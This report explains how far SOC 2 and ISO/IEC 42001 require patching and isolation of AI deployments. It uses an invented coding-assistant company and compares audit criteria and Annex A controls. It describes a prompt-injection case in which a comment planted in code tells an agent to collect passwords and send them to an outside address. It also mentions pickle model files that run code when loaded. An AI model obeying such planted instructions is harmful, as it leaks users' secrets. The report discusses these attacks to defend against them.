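# Do SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover the isolation and patching of AI systems?

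## What are these standards, and what do isolation and patching mean for an AI system?

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 only partly cover the isolation and patching of AI systems. Both require a company to look for risks and act on them, but neither sets a deadline for installing security fixes or requires the company to run model-written code in a sealed-off environment. The company makes those choices, and an auditor judges them against broadly worded requirements.

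SOC 2 is a type of report that accounting firms write about the controls of service companies, most often software and cloud businesses. A control is any measure against a risk, such as a weekly scan for known flaws. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. ISO/IEC 27001 is the older equivalent for information security. No law requires companies to get a SOC 2 report, but banks, healthcare organisations and large firms often demand one before they share data with a supplier, according to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* by Pierce (2026), a longtime SOC 2 auditor.

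Isolation means limits that keep a program from reaching other programs, data, networks or customers. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code, including code that a model wrote. Patching means installing a fix for a known flaw, and a patch window is the time a company allows itself to do this.

### Four kinds of assurance

A supplier that calls itself "certified" may have an accountant's opinion, a certificate for a management system, a pass against a list of fixed technical rules, or a laboratory test of a product. These are assessed by different people who check different things, but buyers often treat them as interchangeable.

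A SOC 2 report gives a licensed accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria, the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), and according to its *System and Organization Controls* page it also sets the professional standards for the work. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which Pierce puts at 3 to 12 months, with a new report each year. The report has no expiry date. To cover the gap before the next one, the company's management can sign a "bridge letter", which carries no auditor's opinion.

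The criteria describe outcomes and leave each company to design its own controls, so two sound SOC 2 reports can describe very different security. Pierce also tells of a client whose software developer had supplied a "SOC 2" that it put together itself. The document had a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management, but no accounting firm's opinion. Pierce, whose firm sells these audits, says that a SOC 2 does not guarantee security and that no audit can.

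The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards with a sister body, the IEC, but does not certify anyone. Independent certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Accreditation is optional, so a buyer who wants that second check has to look for it. An ISO certificate runs on a three-year cycle, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Some certification bodies have printed a one-year expiry date to make sure clients pay for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice and requires the date to follow the three-year cycle.

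An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its affairs. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not any specific AI system. Under the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO, 2023), the organisation sets the scope, which is the part of its activity that the audit covers, and decides which controls it needs. It compares those controls with a reference list of 38 in Annex A and records its reasons for including or leaving out controls in a statement of applicability.

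A technical rulebook leaves much less to the company. Organisations applying for Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that the company IASME runs with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), must state whether they install every high-risk or critical update within 14 days of release. Under the rules in IASME's *Important Update* (2026), which apply to assessments opened after 26 April 2026, an organisation that answers "no" fails the whole assessment, whatever its other answers. At the basic level, a director signs the completed questionnaire and an assessor reviews it. The Plus level adds hands-on testing of a sample of devices. IASME found that a few organisations had passed Plus by updating only the devices in the sample, so assessors who find missing updates now return to test a fresh random sample as well. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to GRC Solutions' *What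 changes were included in the April 2026 update?*, though it describes the organisation only on the day of issue.

The payment-card industry has a longer rulebook, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets out requirements and procedures for testing them. The council qualifies outside firms to assess compliance, while some merchants complete an annual questionnaire, as Mastercard's *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024) explains.

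Of these, only product testing starts from the product a buyer installs. Under Common Criteria, an international programme, a developer hires an accredited laboratory to test a product against a published specification, and a national body oversees the work and publishes the result. The certificate lasts five years by default, but the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Certificate Validity* (2021) calls this an administrative lifespan, which does not show whether the product still resists attack.

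That caveat matters when a product needs patching. Between May and October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried four warnings about the same certified build of Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. Each time, the centre told users to move to a newer version, which it said had no Common Criteria certificate, so customers who wanted to stay on a certified build remained exposed.

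### The example company

This report uses an invented company, Marlpit, as an example throughout. Marlpit sells a coding assistant to other businesses. It runs an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the model's trained parameters. An open-source serving framework loads the model and answers requests to it, and an open-source gateway routes those requests. The assistant includes an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, and the agent runs the code it writes.

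Marlpit holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It has not passed an assessment against a technical rulebook, and no laboratory has tested its assistant. It also has no ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. This matters more than it may seem because, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, organisations are expected to concentrate on features unique to AI, and out-of-date software packages are not unique to AI.

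### The layers of an AI deployment

Marlpit's product consists of several layers of software from different suppliers, and isolation and patching mean something different at each layer. Marlpit runs its own model, but many companies rent one from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table also covers that case.

| Layer | Isolating it | Patching it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Loading the file in a process with no passwords and no internet access | Replacing the file, or converting it to a format that cannot carry code |
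| Serving framework | Keeping the server off the public internet and customers' requests apart | Installing a new version and restarting the server |
| Container and graphics-processor software | Keeping programs in one container away from the host machine and other containers | Updating the host's operating system, the graphics driver and the container image |
| Gateway | Limiting the services it can reach and the keys it holds | Updating the gateway and every package it depends on |
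| Agent tools and connectors | Running tools in a sandbox, with only the access that the task needs | Fixing the company's own tool code and updating connectors from other suppliers |
| Hosted model from a provider | Limiting what data goes out and what the reply can set in motion | Waiting for the provider, or moving to another version of the model |

A model is a very large set of numbers, but some model file formats can also store instructions. Pickle, a common way of saving data in the Python language, can carry instructions that the computer executes as it opens the file, so a tampered model can take over the machine that loads it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats this as a fault in the format and the loading software. Moving to a safe format removes the risk without changing how the model behaves.

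Serving frameworks have bugs, like other software. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), a study of open-source projects, covers five frameworks, including vLLM and SGLang, and its results suggest that developers mostly rely on a single one. If Marlpit is typical, it has no second framework to switch to while it waits for a fix. After an upgrade, the server must reload the whole model, and engineers need to check that speed and output have not changed. Researchers are also searching this layer for flaws more systematically. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, which means sending a program many unexpected inputs until something breaks.

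The framework runs inside a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can defeat the separation. They also share the driver for the graphics processor, the chip that does the model's arithmetic. Marlpit can therefore update everything inside its containers and still be exposed through the host. Flaws at this level can also affect many products. In May 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned of a Linux vulnerability that affected products built on Linux-based systems, and left users to work out which of their products were affected.

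The gateway gives Marlpit's software a single address for all the models it uses, and it usually stores the keys to all of them, so an attacker who gets into the gateway also gets the keys. Patching is also less straightforward here than the table suggests, because a new version can itself be malicious if somebody has taken over the supplier's account. A company that installs every release within the hour gets protection against old flaws but leaves little time for others to spot a bad release first.

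Agent tools turn a model's output into actions. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies the flaws that arise when software trusts that output. In one class, a web page displays model-written content without making it safe first. In another, a program passes the model's output to a function that acts on it. The study rates most of these flaws as high in severity, but they are in ordinary code, so a programmer can fix them. Agents also add other kinds of risk. Joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in four other countries warns of privilege escalation, in which a program gains powers that nobody meant it to have.

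A company that rents its model has the least to do and the least control, since it cannot inspect or patch the provider's servers. In SOC 2 terms, the provider is a subservice organisation, a supplier whose controls the audited service depends on. The buyer has to find out separately how the provider isolates and patches its systems.

### Why a model's behaviour cannot be patched like a library

When somebody finds a flaw in a software library, the maintainers trace it to particular lines of code, change them and release a new version. The flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Scanning tools compare a company's installed versions with the catalogue, and an auditor can look at the results. Most evidence of good patching comes from a routine like this.

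NVIDIA argues that the routine does not fit models. A CVE entry tracks a discrete, fixable weakness. When a cleverly worded request manipulates a model, the model is running its usual calculation, and other models share the weakness, so a CVE entry for one model would not identify a fix to install. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has corrupted in training, because people can identify and replace the corrupted file. The company has some stake in the question, but its argument puts the burden on frameworks, including its own, which is one of the five that the serving study covers.

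The case that matters most for Marlpit is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's David C, compares it with a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless application passes it on for the database to execute. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never mistakes one for the other. A language model has no such separation. It receives its instructions and the text it reads as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its instructions or by marking the outside text as data, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent them completely. He argues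 from how these models work, not from a measured failure rate, and newer models may well resist more attempts. Even so, a lower success rate protects less than a patch would, because an attacker can reword the request and try again.

Researchers do repair a model's behaviour after training, and some call this patching. *PatchBench* (2026) is a test set for one such method, which alters a model's internal calculations to suppress a particular harmful answer. Each item pairs a prompt with a reply in which a specific model gave usable harmful help. The set leaves out borderline replies because they would make it hard to tell whether a repair had worked. It also provides for checks on similar prompts, in case the repair has damaged answers that were fine before. A fix to a software library needs testing too, but its maintainers can identify the faulty lines of code.

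The remaining step is to limit what the model can do when it goes wrong. David C recommends safeguards outside the model, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Suppose a Marlpit customer points the agent at a stranger's code, which contains a comment with instructions to collect any passwords and send them to an outside address. Upgrading the serving framework would not prevent this, and no scanner would list the problem. But if the agent runs its code in a sandbox with no passwords and no internet access, the instructions would achieve very little even if the model obeyed them.

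## What does SOC 2 require for patches, third-party components and isolation?

Marlpit could get a clean SOC 2 report, meaning one in which the auditor has no reservations, even if its agent ran code outside any sandbox and its patching policy had no deadlines. SOC 2 requires the company to control access to its systems, look out for newly discovered flaws, handle changes in an orderly way and assess its suppliers, but the Trust Services Criteria state each duty in only a sentence or so.

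### How the criteria work

Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) lists 61 criteria. A company that wants a report on security alone has to meet only the 33 "common criteria". The other 28 cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which a company can add if its customers care about them. Seventeen of the common criteria come from COSO, a general framework for internal control, and cover topics such as board oversight and risk assessment. The remaining 16, numbered CC6.1 to CC9.2, contain most of what matters for patching and isolation. They cover access, daily operations, changes to systems, and the risks from disruption and suppliers.

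Many of the 16 contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, according to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements for how its system should work. Commitments are whatever management has declared in contracts, service agreements or public statements, so the company partly sets the standard it is judged against. If Marlpit's contracts promise critical fixes within a week, the auditor has to consider whether its controls can deliver that. If they promise only "industry-standard security", the standard is much looser. The report has to describe the main commitments, so buyers can see what was promised. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the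 AICPA's guidance now stresses detail in these descriptions, and merely referring readers to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are examples of what a good control might cover. Management may adapt a point to the company's circumstances or consider something else instead, and the auditor does not have to assess whether the company has addressed every point. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* describes the test as whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria. In 2022 the AICPA revised some of the points of focus but not the criteria, so the wording of the criteria in the 2020 edition still applies.

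Audit firms describe the points of focus differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls the 2022 additions "new control requirements", which overstates them. EY says, more carefully, that a company need not meet every point but should consider whether the new ones apply to it and whether it needs others the AICPA has not listed. A company that ignores a point should expect its auditor to ask why.

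### Isolation: CC6.1, CC6.6, CC6.7 and CC6.8

CC6.1 is the broadest of the access criteria. As Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* reproduces it, a company must implement "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures over protected information assets". Logical access means access through software and networks rather than physical entry. Cloudaware's *CC6.1 The entity implements logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures* lists "Considers Network Segmentation" among the points of focus. Segmentation divides a network so that unrelated systems cannot reach each other. It is the closest these criteria come to isolation, but the wording refers only to considering it.

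Marlpit could write this control for CC6.1: "Production servers run on a private network, separate from the office network, and engineers log in with a password and a hardware key." An auditor can test this control, and it makes it harder for an intruder to get from a stolen laptop to the servers. But it doesn't restrict code already running on the production network. If the agent runs its code on the same machine as the gateway, that code may be able to read the gateway's keys without crossing the boundary that the control protects. Another point of focus under CC6.1, "Assesses New Architectures", gives an auditor a reason to ask about the agent's design.

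CC6.6 covers "threats from sources outside its system boundaries". The 2020 points of focus mention firewalls, intrusion detection and extra authentication for people who log in from outside. Marlpit could write that its firewall accepts only encrypted web traffic and that staff get an alert when somebody repeatedly fails to log in. Prompt injection would get past both, because the attacker's instructions arrive in permitted traffic, as text in a file that a customer has asked the agent to read. The wording of CC6.6 doesn't settle whether Marlpit's controls are enough. An auditor could reasonably object that a stranger's file is a source outside the boundary, so Marlpit has not dealt with the threat. Marlpit could reply that the criterion calls for "logical access security measures" and that a firewall is one.

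CC6.7 would be more useful to an auditor who wanted to examine the sandbox. It requires a company to restrict the movement of information to "authorized internal and external users and processes". Code that an agent has started is a process, and if it can send a customer's passwords to any address on the internet, arguably no restriction applies to it. But the points of focus for CC6.7 concern data-loss prevention tools, encryption, USB drives and mobile devices. Marlpit could cite its encrypted connections and a ban on USB drives, and many auditors would probably ask for nothing more.

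CC6.8 requires controls to "prevent or detect and act upon the introduction of unauthorized or malicious software". A company may therefore choose to catch bad software after it has arrived. Marlpit could write that only its operations team may install software on production servers and that every laptop runs antivirus software. This works well enough for ordinary programs but is awkward for an AI product, because a company that thinks of models as data may never scan a pickle file for hidden instructions. The 2020 edition has a point of focus on scanning outside assets for malware, which Marlpit could extend to the models it downloads.

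The agent's own code is harder to classify, because it is not obvious what "unauthorized" means for a program that a model has just written. Marlpit built its product to run such programs, so it could call all of them authorised, including one that the model wrote because it followed an instruction in a comment in a stranger's code.

### Patching: CC7.1 and CC8.1

CC7.1 requires a company to use detection and monitoring procedures to identify configuration changes that introduce vulnerabilities, and its "susceptibilities to newly discovered vulnerabilities". The criterion requires only that the company identify these problems. A point of focus covers fixing them. In the 2020 edition, it describes scans "on a periodic basis and after any significant change", after which the company "takes action to remediate identified deficiencies on a timely basis". The AICPA sets no specific interval for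 "periodic" or deadline for "timely".

A company that scanned diligently and fixed nothing should still fail, because CC5.1 requires it to choose controls that help bring risks down to acceptable levels. But a company could leave a lot unfixed and still pass. For example, Marlpit could write, "We scan production servers monthly and fix findings according to severity and business impact." The scan might cover the servers' operating system but miss the packages inside the containers, where the serving framework is. It would then miss a serious flaw in the framework, and Marlpit could follow its control perfectly while leaving the flaw in place. The auditor might notice the gap by comparing the scan with a list of everything Marlpit runs. Such a list may well exist, because an inventory of information assets is one of the points of focus under CC6.1.

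Under CC8.1, the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements" changes, which include patches. Marlpit could write a control that requires a ticket, a passing set of automated tests and a second engineer's approval for every change to production. The tickets would be a good record of the patches Marlpit installed, but an auditor who samples them would not find the patches that nobody installed, because those have no ticket.

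The AICPA partly closed this gap in 2022 with a new point of focus called "Manages Patch Changes". Cloudaware's *CC8.1-14 Manages Patch Changes* reproduces the text, which calls for a process to "identify, evaluate, test, approve, and implement patches in a timely manner" for both infrastructure and software. Identifying and evaluating are the useful steps, because a company that does both will have a list that includes the patches it rejected or postponed. Wolf & Company also expects the company to verify the patch afterwards, which is sensible but is not one of the AICPA's five steps.

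The point still allows a slow policy. Suppose Marlpit's platform team reviews the available patches once a quarter, then tests and installs those it considers relevant. A fix for the serving framework released the day after a review would wait about three months. An auditor who knew that attackers were already using the flaw might well refuse to call that timely, but another might accept it because Marlpit had followed its own policy. Cyber Essentials sets a 14-day limit for serious updates, so a three-month wait for one would clearly fail.

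Software that claims to check these points also deserves some suspicion. Cloudaware, which sells tools for managing cloud systems, links three automated checks to the point of focus "Manages Patch Changes". All three inspect settings on SQL Server databases in Google's cloud: a trace flag, a limit on user connections and a set of user options. Those settings may be worth checking, but they wouldn't show whether Marlpit had installed a patch. A company could pass all three checks while running a serving framework that is a year out of date.

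CC8.1 can also delay a patch, since the flaw stays open during testing and approval. The 2020 edition addresses this with a point of focus on emergency changes, which describes a separate process for changes that cannot wait. Marlpit would benefit from writing one for its serving framework, where engineers might otherwise put off patches because a restart interrupts customers.

### Third-party components: CC9.2

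CC9.2 requires that the company "assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners". Its points of focus give more detail, including setting requirements for suppliers, with service levels, and periodically assessing the risks that suppliers and their own suppliers present. The 2022 revision added a point of focus called "Identifies Vulnerabilities". Cloudaware's *CC3.2-8 Analyzes Threats and Vulnerabilities From Vendors, Business Partners, and Other Parties* reproduces a related point, under the risk-assessment criterion CC3.2, on analysing the threats and vulnerabilities that arise from vendors providing goods and services.

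All this assumes that the company has some kind of relationship with the supplier. Marlpit could write that it keeps a list of vendors, reads each important vendor's SOC 2 report every year and follows up any problems. The list would include its cloud host and payroll provider, but it might well omit the serving framework and the gateway, the third-party components that handle every customer request. Both are open-source projects that Marlpit downloaded for free, with no contract or promised service level, and there may be nobody to answer a security questionnaire.

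None of the 16 criteria deals specifically with open-source dependencies, but some can still cover them. A downloaded framework is software that Marlpit "acquires" under CC8.1, it can contain newly discovered flaws under CC7.1, and a tampered release would be malicious software under CC6.8. But Marlpit wrote the controls for each of these criteria, and if those controls concern only servers and laptops, they can miss the framework.

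Companies that rent a model must determine whether the provider is an ordinary vendor or a subservice organisation. A provider is a subservice organisation if the company needs the provider's controls, together with its own, to keep its commitments to customers. The report must then disclose the arrangement. For an ordinary vendor, CC9.2 and an annual review may be enough. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (2023) tells companies to ask much the same question about the software tools they use to operate their controls. If a coding assistant sends its customers' source code to a model provider, it is hard to argue that the provider's security is not part of what the customers were promised.

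### Is it a weakness that the company chooses?

The AICPA means the criteria to be flexible, so it leaves each company to choose its own controls. It uses the same text for several kinds of examination, including ones on a company's whole cybersecurity programme and on manufacturers' supply chains, and a patch deadline that suited a payroll website might be dangerous in a factory. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the 2022 update kept this approach and does not define the controls. This flexibility explains why the criteria set no patch deadline, and probably why they don't require a sandbox for AI agents.

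There is a fair case for this. The criteria date from 2017, before anybody sold coding agents, yet an auditor can apply them to Marlpit without waiting for a new edition. The AICPA lists new technologies among the sources of risk a company must address, and CC3.4 requires the company to identify and assess changes that could significantly affect its controls. An agent that runs its own code is surely such a change. In a notice for a webcast on SOC reporting, KPMG says auditors and companies need to understand when AI is relevant to an examination and how it may affect risk assessment, system descriptions and controls. A fixed deadline can also do harm because, as with the gateway, a company that rushes to install every release may install a malicious one.

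Auditing a sandbox is not difficult once a company has one. Marlpit could state that its agent runs code in a container with no passwords and no internet access, and that an automated test confirms this every day. The auditor could check the settings and a sample of the daily results, and a Type 2 report would describe those tests and what they showed. A company can go further with a SOC 2+ examination, in which the auditor also tests it against a second set of requirements, perhaps one that does contain deadlines. BDO distinguishes this from including a table in the report that maps SOC 2 to another framework. The auditor's opinion covers the additional requirements only if the auditor tested them.

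Another company can get an equally clean report with much weaker controls. Here are the controls Marlpit could write, next to those of an imaginary competitor that sells the same product.

| Criterion | Marlpit | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Separate office and production networks | The same, and a separate container for each customer's agent |
| CC6.6 | Firewall and login alerts | The same, and the agent loses access to company systems once it has read outside text |
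| CC6.8 | Restricted installation and antivirus software | The same, and a ban on model files that can carry code |
| CC7.1 | Monthly scan of servers | Daily scan of servers and of every package inside the containers |
| CC8.1 | Approval for each change; quarterly patch review | Approval for each change; patch window of days for serious flaws |
| CC9.2 | Annual review of vendors | The same, and a named engineer who follows each open-source project |

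Both sets of controls could support a clean report. SOC 2 has no grades, so the opinions at the front of the two reports could have almost the same wording.

Attempts to match SOC 2 criteria to specific controls have produced very different lists. The AICPA's own mapping to SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has 385 pairs of a criterion and a related control. Open Security Architecture had AI models rate each criterion three times, kept the controls that at least two of the ratings named, and ended up with only 135 of those pairs. Both lists may be right, because the AICPA included every control that had some relation to a criterion. But a company can't learn from either list what CC7.1 requires.

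How much this matters depends on what the buyer reads. A Type 2 report sets out the controls, the auditor's tests and the results, so a buyer who compared Marlpit's report with its competitor's would see the difference in an afternoon. A buyer who only checks that a company has SOC 2 would not see it, nor would one who accepts a SOC 3 report, a shorter document that gives the auditor's opinion without describing the tests. Auditors can test controls around AI, as the defenders of flexible criteria say, but only if the company has written such controls or the auditor is willing to insist that a criterion cannot be met without them. The wording of the criteria gives an auditor little basis for insisting.

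### The drafts of October and November 2026

The AICPA announced a draft revision of the criteria on 28 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried the next day. Much of what companies wrote about SOC 2 in 2026 is therefore out of date. In August, Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) correctly told clients that the AICPA had published no new requirements, and listed AI security and the software supply chain among the subjects of speculation.

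*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of the draft. The AICPA would merge overlapping criteria, drop criteria that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It would also add points of focus on AI, covering governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions.

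For Marlpit, the most important of these is prompt manipulation. With only a firewall and login alerts against outside threats, the company would have a hard time explaining to an auditor how it had considered that point. It could filter suspicious text before it reaches the model, or put the agent in a sandbox so that a successful attack achieved little. The sandbox is much the better control if David C of the NCSC is right that nobody may ever prevent prompt injection completely, but a company could presumably address the point with a filter. And if the new points of focus have the same force as the present ones, a company could leave some of them out.

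Umesh's list of AI subjects does not include the patching of serving frameworks, the sandboxing of agents or the security of suppliers. The revised criteria could still affect all three, since Umesh does not name the areas in which the AICPA would add requirements. The proposal is some evidence against the view that general wording is enough, because the AICPA would have less reason to spell out AI risks if auditors were reliably covering them under the existing criteria.

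Anyone can comment on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Until then the 2017 criteria remain in force, with the 2022 points of focus. Since an examination that begins late in 2027 can end well into 2028, buyers will probably receive reports under both versions for a while and will need to check which one the auditor used.

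*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a second proposal, made in November, to update the rules for how a company describes its system. The description determines what a buyer can learn from the report. BDO lists nine current description criteria, which require a company to describe the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind its service, and to disclose certain failures and significant changes during the period. A careful reader of Marlpit's description should therefore be able to tell whether the system the auditor examined included the serving framework and the gateway.

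The company must also list its complementary user entity controls, which are the measures it expects customers to take themselves. Marlpit could say there that customers are responsible for deciding which code the agent may open and for keeping passwords out of that code. Customers would then bear most of the risk of prompt injection, even if they had not read the list.

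## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 require for the same things?

ISO/IEC 42001 has no control on patching, sandboxing or runtime isolation. A certified company needs a process for updating its AI system, but it writes that process itself, and it needs a sandbox only if it decides so in its own risk assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on software vulnerabilities, network separation and suppliers, but it sets no patch deadline and doesn't mention AI agents. Marlpit holds only the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so its certification body had no reason to check it against the ISO/IEC 27001 controls.

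### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and is identical to the international text. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and a certified organisation has to meet all of them. ISO gives its management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, the same clause numbers and much of the same wording.

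Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its role, for example as a provider or user of AI, and to set the scope of its management system. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including the work on risk, and clause 7 covers resources, staff skills and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and control relevant external products and services. Clauses 9 and 10 require internal audits, regular reviews by senior management, and corrections when something goes wrong.

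An organisation should identify a risk such as an agent running hostile code under clause 6. It first decides how much risk it will accept. It identifies the risks to its AI objectives, estimates their consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and judges how likely each one is. For the risks it won't accept, it decides which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A in case it has missed any, and adds any necessary controls that Annex A lacks. Management has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

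The link to AI objectives matters because the organisation chooses them. Annex C suggests objectives such as security and maintainability but requires none of them. If Marlpit's objectives covered only accurate and unbiased code, its staff might never list stolen passwords as an AI risk. An auditor could still object, because clause 6 also requires the organisation to address risks to prevent or reduce "undesired effects".

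The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment of how the AI system affects people and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". Prompt injection is well known, so it is surely foreseeable that a stranger could plant instructions in code that Marlpit's agent reads. The people affected would include developers whose passwords leak. Marlpit must consider the results in its risk assessment, so an auditor who found nothing about prompt injection in either document would have good reason to ask why.

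Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 offers 38 controls in nine groups: policies (3), internal organisation (2), resources (5), impact assessment (4), the AI system life cycle (9), data (5), information for interested parties (4), use of AI systems (3), and relationships with third parties and customers (3). Published summaries often get this wrong. Bastion, a compliance company, counts 39 controls, and GSDC's *The ISO 42001 Compliance Toolkit* (2026) gives 37. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes A.5 as eight controls on the life cycle, but A.5 has four controls on impact assessment, and the life cycle controls are in A.6.

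Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists A.4.5 as "AI system continuity and resilience", which could mislead a buyer into thinking that it requires protection against failures and attacks. In the standard, A.4.5 is named "System and computing resources" and requires only that the organisation document those resources. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses that name in its crosswalk, which is based on the final draft of the standard.

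Annex B gives guidance on each control. An organisation has to consider it but can change it or use its own approach instead, without having to justify doing so. In practice, the guidance has roughly the same force as a point of focus in SOC 2.

### The controls nearest to patching and isolation

Group A.4 is about keeping records. Under A.4.4, Marlpit documents its tooling, including its serving framework, since the guidance lists deployment software as tooling. Under A.4.5, it documents its computing resources, and the guidance suggests details such as location, processing capacity and the environmental impact of the hardware. Neither control's guidance suggests recording version numbers. Marlpit could satisfy A.4.4 by listing its serving framework by name, but nobody could tell from the list whether a newly announced flaw affected the framework.

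Group A.6, on the life cycle, is more relevant. A.6.2.4 requires the company to define how it will verify and validate the system. Marlpit could include a test in which the agent tries to reach the internet from a sandbox, but the examples in the guidance mostly concern error rates, test data and whether people can interpret the output. A.6.2.5 requires a deployment plan and a check that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before release. The guidance adds that a company may deploy the software and the model separately, which matters for Marlpit because replacing the model does not update the framework.

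The closest control to patching in ISO/IEC 42001 is A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. The company must "define and document the necessary elements for the ongoing operation of the AI system", which should include at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the guidance, the company should have an update process that covers the affected components, a schedule and information for users, and critical issues can make an update necessary. But the company sets the schedule, so Marlpit's quarterly patch review could meet this control.

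A.6.2.6 on its own only requires the organisation to define and document the elements needed for an AI system's ongoing operation. Clause 8 also requires it to implement its controls and monitor whether they work. Marlpit would therefore breach the standard if its engineers ignored its patching policy, but might not if they followed a policy that allowed slow patching.

Under the guidance for A.6.2.6, companies should also identify security threats specific to AI. The examples given are data poisoning, model stealing (copying a model) and model inversion (recovering training data from a model). All three concern the model and its data. The examples don't include prompt injection or code that escapes from its sandbox.

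ISO/IEC 42001's control A.6.2.8 requires a company to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data involved and any output outside the intended range. This log would help after an incident, but it wouldn't necessarily show which commands an AI agent ran or which addresses its code contacted.

The supplier control, A.10.3, requires a process to ensure that the company's use of outside products fits its approach to responsible AI. Its guidance mentions models and software libraries, so it is easier to apply to Marlpit's open-source components than SOC 2's vendor criterion. The guidance also says that companies should require a supplier to take corrective action when a component doesn't perform as intended. A company can require this of a paid vendor, but Marlpit has no contract with the volunteers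 who maintain its gateway. A.10.4, on customers, allows a company to treat some risks by informing its customers so that they can deal with them, much like the customer responsibilities listed in a SOC 2 report.

Neither the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 nor their guidance mentions patching, sandboxing or runtime isolation. NIST's crosswalk maps its AI Risk Management Framework to the draft standard. For the item on evaluating a system's security and resilience, it lists seven matches, including roles, impact assessment, design documents and data management, but not operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6). Open Security Architecture compares the standard with the US government's SP 800-53 catalogue and links fixing flaws to A.6.2.6. It finds no match for the catalogue's controls on protecting network boundaries or isolating processes. Its control names are unreliable, but the text of the standard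 supports this finding.

### What ISO/IEC 27001 adds

The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2022, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (2023) is identical to it. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls. According to ISMS.online, a compliance software company, eleven were new in 2022, including configuration management, secure coding and the use of cloud services. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on each control. The table compares the relevant controls with their nearest equivalents in ISO/IEC 42001.

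| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | A.6.2.6: define and document repairs and updates | A.8.8: obtain information about vulnerabilities, evaluate exposure and take appropriate measures |
| Configuration | A.4.4 and A.4.5: document tools and computing resources | A.8.9: set, document, monitor and review configurations, including security settings |
| Networks | No equivalent | A.8.22: segregate groups of services, users and systems |
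| Development and production | Guidance to A.6.2.5: allow for differences between environments | A.8.31: separate and secure development, test and production environments |
| Writing software | A.6.1.3: define processes for responsible design and development | A.8.25 and A.8.28: set rules for secure development and apply secure coding principles |
| Suppliers | A.10.3: make sure the use of outside products fits the approach to responsible AI | A.5.19 to A.5.23: manage security risks from suppliers, the technology supply chain and cloud services |

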